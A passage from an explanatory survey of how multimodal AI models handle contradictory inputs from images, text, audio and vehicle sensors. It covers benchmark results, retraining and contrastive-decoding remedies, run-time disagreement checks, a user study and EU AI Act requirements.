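Another approach gives less weight to a source that is uncertain or disagrees with the rest, as in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026). Like a majority vote, this can suppress the only source that is right. With two sources, each disagrees equally with the other, so their weights can differ only if their uncertainty does.

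The evidence for these methods comes largely from standard classification datasets. *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* tests conflict by adding noise to some of the inputs in a collection of handwritten digits. The inputs are different sets of measurements of the same images, so they are a poor stand-in for a camera and a microphone. Adding noise also doesn't create a clear-cut conflict between them.

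### Cameras, radar and lidar

Companies that build self-driving cars disagree about whether extra sensors make contradictions easier or harder to handle. Tesla relies on cameras. In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) make driving less safe because of "sensor contention", meaning that when they disagree with the cameras, it isn't clear which the car should trust. Waymo uses all three. The system it described in 2024 had microphones as well as 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars with overlapping views, so that one kind of sensor could help where another was weak, such as at night or in bad weather.

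Musk raises a real problem, common to systems with two sensors. Removing one sensor ends the disagreement, but the remaining sensor can still be wrong. MCAS on the 737 MAX was vulnerable to this because it acted on one sensor's reading without comparing it with another. The better argument for using cameras alone is that a second sensor adds its own false alarms. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles but brake needlessly more often, as in the second row of the voting table, and sudden braking is dangerous on a motorway.

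The sensors also do different jobs. Radar can measure an approaching car's speed directly, but it can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it can't confirm or contradict what a camera reports about that colour. Fog can impair cameras and lidar together, so their agreement in fog is weaker evidence that they are right. Whether the extra sensors help overall depends on how well the software uses them. A fair test would run the same driving software over the same roads with and without each sensor, and count missed hazards and needless stops.

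### Tests of driving models

Researchers have also begun to test vision-language models as drivers or driving assistants, mostly by damaging the images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Qwen3.5-9B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, on four sets of questions about driving. Some questions came with a single image, others with several camera views or a series of frames. Damaged images affected both the models' accuracy and how well their confidence matched it, but the effects varied with the model, the questions and the type of input. A good result with one camera setup is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well with another. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) also tests driving models with damaged images and degraded sensors, on the grounds that accuracy in good conditions isn't enough.

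*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which models predict the path a car should take. It corrupts either the sensor data or the written prompt, for example by overwriting a command. Models that used language handled most kinds of corrupted sensor data better than models that didn't, but the researchers still judged them not robust enough.

None of these tests addresses the dispute over lidar. *RoboDriveVLM* notes that the language-based driving systems of its time could take only images and text, so they had no lidar data that could conflict with the camera images. The damaged images test how the systems handle noise, not contradictory inputs. An overwritten command comes closer, since it can tell the car to go straight when the picture clearly shows a bend.

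### Monitors that watch and listen

There is even less evidence on systems that monitor buildings, patients, drivers or machinery. None of these studies audited an installed system that combines sound and pictures, so they can't show how often disagreement between the two causes such systems to miss an alarm or raise a false one.

In laboratory tests, models that process video often neglect the sound, so a security monitor built on one might describe a quiet room while someone off camera is calling for help. Recognizing a sound may not be enough either, as Mangla's scenario with the beeping medical monitor showed. But these tests used general models with short clips or simulated calls. An installed monitor may have a separate detector for breaking glass or screams, which can raise an alarm whatever the camera shows.

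Hospital monitoring shows why a system shouldn't simply discard or average conflicting readings. A bedside monitor can measure heart rate with electrodes on the chest and with a clip on the finger. If the electrodes show 80 beats a minute and the clip detects no pulse, the clip has probably slipped. But the patient may be in cardiac arrest, because a heart's electrical activity can continue after it stops pumping blood. In that case, both sensors are right, because one measures electrical signals and the other blood flow. A system that ignored the clip as unreliable, or averaged the two readings to 40, would hide the emergency.

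## Repairs in the model and checks around it

When a model neglects one of its sources, developers can change the model or add checks around it. Changing the model may only replace one fixed preference with another. A successful repair should make the model rely on a recording when the speech is clear and on a written record when noise makes the speech inaudible. It should also leave the model as accurate as before when its sources agree, since they usually do.

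### Training a model to reject false premises

The example of the surfing dog with no ball comes from MMMC, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built from 20,000 photographs and questions. A language model rewrote an ordinary question about each photograph so that it contained a false detail, and people checked the results. The false details concern objects, attributes or relationships, the three types of conflict described earlier. One picture of a hummingbird comes with the question "How many fins does the fish have?"

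The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest was a prompt that asked the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce reference replies to 10,000 of the questions. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own replies to 1,000 questions. Each reply earned +1 if a language model judged that it meant the same as the reference, and -1 otherwise.

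The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged to have accepted the false detail. Zhang and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as a judge and got broadly similar results, but Llama had supplied the rewards in training.

| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 57.0 | not tested | not tested |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
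| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |

Without a remedy, every model accepted more than 40% of the false details. The prompt helped two models and made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest acceptance rates but was less stable. InstructBLIP's result varied by about 18 points between runs, and it began to produce long, repetitive text. The judge's score for its overall reply quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4, so some of its apparent improvement came from useless replies. Relationship conflicts remained hard. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2-VL-7B still accepted 39.5% of them, compared with 13.6% of object conflicts.

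The main weakness of MMMC is that every question in its training and test sets contains a false detail. A model that denied whatever a question mentioned would get a perfect score, and nothing in the training discourages that. Zhang and colleagues also tested the retrained models on nine general benchmarks. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores hardly changed on most of them, so it hadn't started denying everything, but InstructBLIP lost half its score on one benchmark after supervised fine-tuning. Many of those benchmarks offer fixed answers, however, which leave little room for disputing the question. The CLASH training described earlier is better evidence on this point, because it barely lowered LLaVA's accuracy on captions that matched their photographs.

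MMMC teaches models to favor the picture over the question's wording, which is right when someone asks about a picture. It doesn't teach them to weigh the two against each other, and the same preference would be wrong when the picture is out of date and the text corrects it.

Irrelevant text can also cause a model to make mistakes, even when it contradicts nothing. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, wrote questions that a model could answer from only one source, then added irrelevant material from the other. Of the questions that seven open models answered correctly from the image alone, they got between 3.4% and 13.6% wrong when an irrelevant caption was added. Retraining on part of the dataset cut this rate by 29% to 51% and lowered scores on standard tasks by an average of 0.1 points. So models can learn to disregard irrelevant text with little loss on other tasks, although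 the study doesn't show that they would then resist false text. Models that were better at answering from a source alone were also distracted from it less often (the correlation was -0.90), which suggests that improving perception may partly fix the problem.

### Training a model to listen

Omni-modal models often identify a sound from the picture instead of the audio, and ordinary training does little to correct this. In most videos that show a cello, the cello can also be heard, so a model that answers "yes" to "Is there a cello sound?" is usually right and gets the same reward whether or not it used the audio.

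Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, built training examples in which this habit fails. They took two clips for which the same question had different answers, such as one with a cello playing and one without, and paired each clip's image with each clip's sound. This gives four examples, two original and two mixed. In all four, the right answer depends only on the sound if the question is about the sound, and only on the image if it is about the image. A model that answers a question about sound from the image therefore gets two of the four wrong. Checking whether the image and sound belong together doesn't help either, because each answer is right for one original example and one mixed one.

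The same four combinations measure how much the image influences a model. Take the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and suppose it is +3 when the clip has both the cello's image and its sound, +1 when it has only one of them, and -1 when it has neither. Changing the sound moves this number by 2 on average, and so does changing the image. If $E_A$ and $E_V$ are the average effects of sound and image, the shortcut index is

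$$\text{SI} = \frac{|E_V|}{|E_A| + |E_V|} = \frac{2}{2+2} = 0.5.$$

On questions about sound, a model that only listens would score 0. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, another small open model, both scored close to 0.5.

Ma and Lin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on 6,176 such examples from music videos. On test questions, the model's index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. To find out which part of the training mattered, they also trained versions that left out parts of it. The table shows, in percentages, how each version answered questions about sound in the mixed test examples.

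| Training examples | Followed the sound | Followed the image | Unusable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| One source removed instead of swapped | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |
| Mixed examples labelled "mismatch" | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 |
| Only one mixed example from each pair | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| All four combinations | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |

Training with one source removed taught the model little, since a missing image doesn't contradict the sound. Training it to report mismatches was worse, because it then often reported a mismatch instead of answering the question. In a separate experiment, training on the original clips alone barely changed how often the model followed the sound. The model needed conflicting examples whose answers came from the source named in the question.

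The retrained model learned to tell from the question which source to use, rather than simply favoring sound over pictures. On questions about the picture, the influence of the sound also fell, almost to zero. But training never varied how clear each source was, and the study didn't test whether the model would rely less on a noisy recording.

Full retraining caused no clear loss of accuracy on original clips, where sound and picture match. Accuracy on sound questions rose from 64.2% to 72.3%. The changes on picture questions (83.3% to 80.6%) and on questions that needed both (50.7% to 53.9%) were small enough to be chance. The repair also carried over to everyday sounds, which the training hadn't covered. The model followed the sound in 62.5% of those conflicts, up from 44.4%.

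The repaired model still made many errors. Three in ten of its answers to the mixed examples followed the image, and some answers got worse. In one set of 260, 84 answers switched towards the sound and 37 switched away from it. In one example, the model described the violin melody on the soundtrack but still answered from the image. Because the training covered only the final answer, the model left its description of the audio blank in more than four out of five replies on a separate benchmark, AVHBench, so a user couldn't tell what it had detected in the audio.

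AVHBench also includes questions about whether a visible object can be heard. With further reinforcement learning, the repaired model's score on those questions rose 11.3 points, from 61.9% to 73.2%, the largest gain of any method Ma and Lin list. But the unmodified model scored about the same (73.0%) in the tests of two competing methods.

Rewarding a model for describing its sources did not work as a substitute. Ma and Lin tried several such rewards, with another model judging the descriptions. The three that they tested fully all increased the influence of the image. One judge gave credit for the visual description about three times as often as for the audio description, so the training favoured visual information. The method in *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) swaps soundtracks and trains the model to prefer a description of the real sound to one that names what is on screen. In Ma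 and Lin's comparison, that method gained 2.6 points on the same AVHBench questions.

### Subtracting the prediction made without a source

Contrastive decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks each word. The software runs the model twice, once normally and once with a source removed or damaged, and then favors the words that the source made more likely. If $z$ is a word's logit in the normal run and $z'$ its logit in the other, the new logit is

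$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 + \alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z',$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

For example, a video shows a dog while a doorbell rings on the soundtrack, and a user asks what can be heard. The table gives logits for the two answers, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Answer | Normal run | Sound muted | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2 × 3.0 - 3.2 = 2.8 |
| Doorbell | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 - 0.5 = 3.5 |

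The model would normally have answered "dog", and now it answers "doorbell".

With the sound muted, "dog" leads by 2.7. The sound cuts that lead to 1.0, a shift of 1.7 toward "doorbell". With $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction doubles this shift to 3.4, which is enough to change the answer. It doubles the sound's contribution even when the sound is misleading. If the dog really is barking, but a muffled recording makes the bark sound a little like a bell, the sound might shift the scores by 1.4 toward "doorbell". The model would normally still answer "dog", but doubling the shift to 2.8 would make it wrongly answer "doorbell". Contrastive decoding therefore applies a fixed preference for the chosen source, and the developer sets its strength in advance.

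*MAD* (2026) first asks the model whether the question calls for audio, video or both, and weights the sources accordingly. According to *CAD* (2026), the method then evaluates four versions of the input at every step: with both sources, with only the audio, with only the video, and with neither. In Ma and Lin's comparison, it gained 5.7 points on the AVHBench audio questions, against 2.8 for an earlier contrastive method. However, its weights don't take into account how clear the recording is.

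The gains are often modest. Piao and colleagues used contrastive decoding to give sound more weight in Gemma 4, which rarely acknowledged conflicts in their benchmark. The rate of unbiased replies rose by 2.2% when the image contained a written claim and the sound a spoken one, and by 13.5% when a photograph accompanied a spoken claim. They present this as a diagnostic test, not a complete solution. *The Cost of Language* (2026) compared several contrastive methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 771 questions about images, and found average gains of 0.9 to 3.4 points. Its own method gained 2.5 points on counting and none on judging where objects were in relation to each other.

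Researchers also dispute why contrastive decoding appears to work. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested three methods meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in a photograph. A useful correction should push harder against "yes" when the object is absent. The correction from the method that adds noise to the image pushed harder against a wrong "yes" than a right one only 52.3% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In captioning, most of the improvement came from an accompanying rule that discards unlikely words, which makes the model behave almost as if it always chose the most likely word. When the researchers replaced the correction with random numbers of a similar size, the scores stayed the same or improved. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already called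 the methods' results on one popular benchmark highly misleading.

Those tests had no contradictory inputs, so they don't show whether the subtraction helps when a picture and a soundtrack disagree. Muting a misleading source may isolate its influence better than adding noise to a photograph does. But studies of contrastive decoding on contradictory inputs should include the same random control, because any improvement could otherwise come from the word-discarding rule.

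The method also has practical limits. It needs at least two runs for every word instead of one, and access to logits, which many commercial services restrict. It also needs an input to remove or weaken, so *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) doesn't apply the visual version to conflicts between a text and the model's parametric knowledge, where there is no image.

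Editing a model's activations by steering its arbitration heads also worked only when someone had specified which source to follow. Probe-guided rejection caught more false details but also rejected more true ones. Deleting a mechanism can do wider damage. Cho and colleagues report that removing the text circuit from their audio models impaired the models' core language abilities.

### Asking about each source separately

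Checks outside the model work on closed systems as well as open ones. The most direct check is to ask the question once with each source and compare the answers. With two sources this takes two runs, or three if the system also answers from both together. If the answers differ, the system issues a warning.

How well this works depends almost entirely on how accurate the model is with each source alone, because every mistake on one source looks like a conflict. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability $a_1$ from one source and $a_2$ from the other, and the errors are independent. When the sources agree, the system gives a false alarm if exactly one answer is wrong, which happens with probability

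$$F = a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1).$$

When the sources conflict, a single error makes the two answers match, so the check misses the conflict with the same probability $F$.

The next table applies this to accuracy figures from Billa's speech test and from the experiment in which Restrepo and colleagues gave GPT-5 chest X-rays and patient records. All figures are percentages. The last two columns are estimates, and the last one assumes that 1% of requests contain a conflict.

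| Model and sources | Recording or X-ray alone | Text alone | False alarms when sources agree | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, speech | 97.2 | 98.2 | 4.5 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, speech | 92.7 | 98.1 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 77.9 | 77.2 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5, X-rays | 67 | 83 | 39 | 2 |

The check might be worth having for Gemini, where it would catch about 95 of the 100 conflicts in 10,000 requests and raise about 445 false alarms. For GPT-5 on X-rays, it would flag more than a third of all patients, so a hospital might as well check everyone. False alarms were also common in an experiment, where the version of head steering that first compared a model's predictions from each source mistook 26% of aligned inputs for conflicts.

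Each separate answer also has to be based on its own source. Models often answer medical questions even without an image, so an "image-only" answer may be a guess from the wording of the question. Running the question alone can reveal such guessing. *BUZZY* (2026) found on three benchmarks that correct answers generally differed more from the model's text-only predictions than incorrect ones did. An answer that barely changes when the image is added is therefore more suspect, though some questions are easy enough to answer without it. Separate runs also can't handle questions that need both sources, such as whether the person in red is the one speaking.

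### Reversing the order and transcribing first

Repeating the question with the sources in the opposite order takes one extra run. False alarms should be rare, because order made almost no difference in most of Li and colleagues' tests when the text agreed with the image or recording. However, the check misses many conflicts. In their test of Qwen2.5-VL on the GQA photographs, putting the image last raised the share of answers that followed it by about 17 points. If all the changes went in that direction, the check would have missed the other 83% of the conflicts. A developer can use it to find unstable answers, but an answer may also be stable because the model ignored the same source both times.

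For speech, a system can transcribe the recording first and compare text with text. This adds one run of a speech recognizer, usually a much smaller model. In Billa's test, it almost eliminated the preference for the wrong transcript, but it made Gemini less accurate when nothing contradicted the recording. On Billa's figures, transcribing first would lower the error rate by about 8.4 points on requests that come with a contradictory text and raise it by about 3.3 points on requests that come with only the recording. If all requests were of these two kinds, it would reduce total errors only if more than about 28% of them contained a conflict, which would be true of few applications.

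A developer can use the recording for the main answer, to keep the tone of voice and any background sounds, and use the transcript only as a check. If the answers from the recording and the transcript differ, there is either a conflict or a transcription error, and in a medical note both are worth reviewing.

### Swapping inputs before release

Swap tests need labelled examples, so they belong before release, when they add no computation to each answer. A design like Ma and Lin's takes four runs for each pair of examples, so testing 400 pairs takes 1,600 runs. If a model followed the wrong source in 20% of 400 independent conflicts, the uncertainty would be about 4 percentage points either way. A test of that size can catch a serious problem but is too imprecise to compare two good models.

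The replacement should change only the relevant fact. A test also needs replacements that leave the right answer the same, because models changed some of their answers even after X-ray swaps of this kind. A release test should also use the product's own prompts and source order, given how much both affected the results in earlier tests.

A less obvious mistake is to reuse a model's written reasoning when testing how it responds to changed inputs. Ma and Lin took completed replies to 179 prompts, kept the reasoning fixed, and changed the image or sound. The model's preference between the answers hardly changed, because it depended far more on the text it had already written than on the media. A tester who reused old reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model ignored its inputs. The model has to write a new reply for each version of the input.

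Developers can also use these tests to decide which warnings to build. If a model follows the record when it contradicts the X-ray, but reads X-rays well alone, comparing its separate answers from each source is promising. If it reads X-rays badly, no comparison will help much, and the system shouldn't answer such questions without a radiologist.

### Showing people where the sources disagree

Every run-time check needs a way to handle the disagreements it finds, and often the system sends them to a person. In the example with Gemini, 10,000 requests would produce about 540 warnings, which would take nine hours to review at a minute each. The reviewer would also need the original recording, because another transcript could repeat the error.

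*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see what an AI concluded from each source. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but weren't professionals. For each of 16 cars, they saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, and judged whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Independent experts had already determined the right answers.

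Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall advice. The others also saw its separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the specifications alone. The overall advice was right for 75% of the cars both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they didn't, so agreement was no sign that the advice was correct. The table gives percentages.

| Separate verdicts | Followed correct advice, verdicts hidden | Followed correct advice, verdicts shown | Rejected wrong advice, verdicts hidden | Rejected wrong advice, verdicts shown |
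|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8 | 80.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Disagreed | 68.8 | 69.4 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| All cars | 69.8 | 74.7 | 41.9 | 35.8 |

When people saw that the verdicts matched, they took this as confirmation and followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement made almost no difference to how often they followed the advice. Showing the verdicts raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points overall, which could be chance, and any gain came from following the AI more often, not from spotting its mistakes. The best-performing group, which saw all the verdicts with written explanations, was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% it would have reached by always following the AI.

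Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points. People who saw them followed correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they rejected wrong advice.

In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and people who received feedback might learn to use it. In this experiment, disagreement did not predict errors by design, and participants never found out whether they had been right. The result about agreement applies most directly to products. People seem to have treated the two verdicts as two opinions, although both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice. Neither idea has been tested yet.

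### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. The article mentions technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Providers must also include the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions.

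Under the EU AI Act, AI that interprets X-rays and needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk, whereas an AI scribe that only drafts notes may not. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

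A patient record that contradicts an X-ray could plausibly count as an inconsistency in the system's environment, but Article 15 doesn't mention contradictory inputs or prescribe a test. It leaves the details to technical standards and to benchmarks, which the European Commission has to encourage. It is unclear whether any official standard includes a test of how a model handles contradictory inputs. A provider could therefore report high accuracy based only on cases where the record and the X-ray agree, and a hospital couldn't tell from that figure how the model performs when they conflict.
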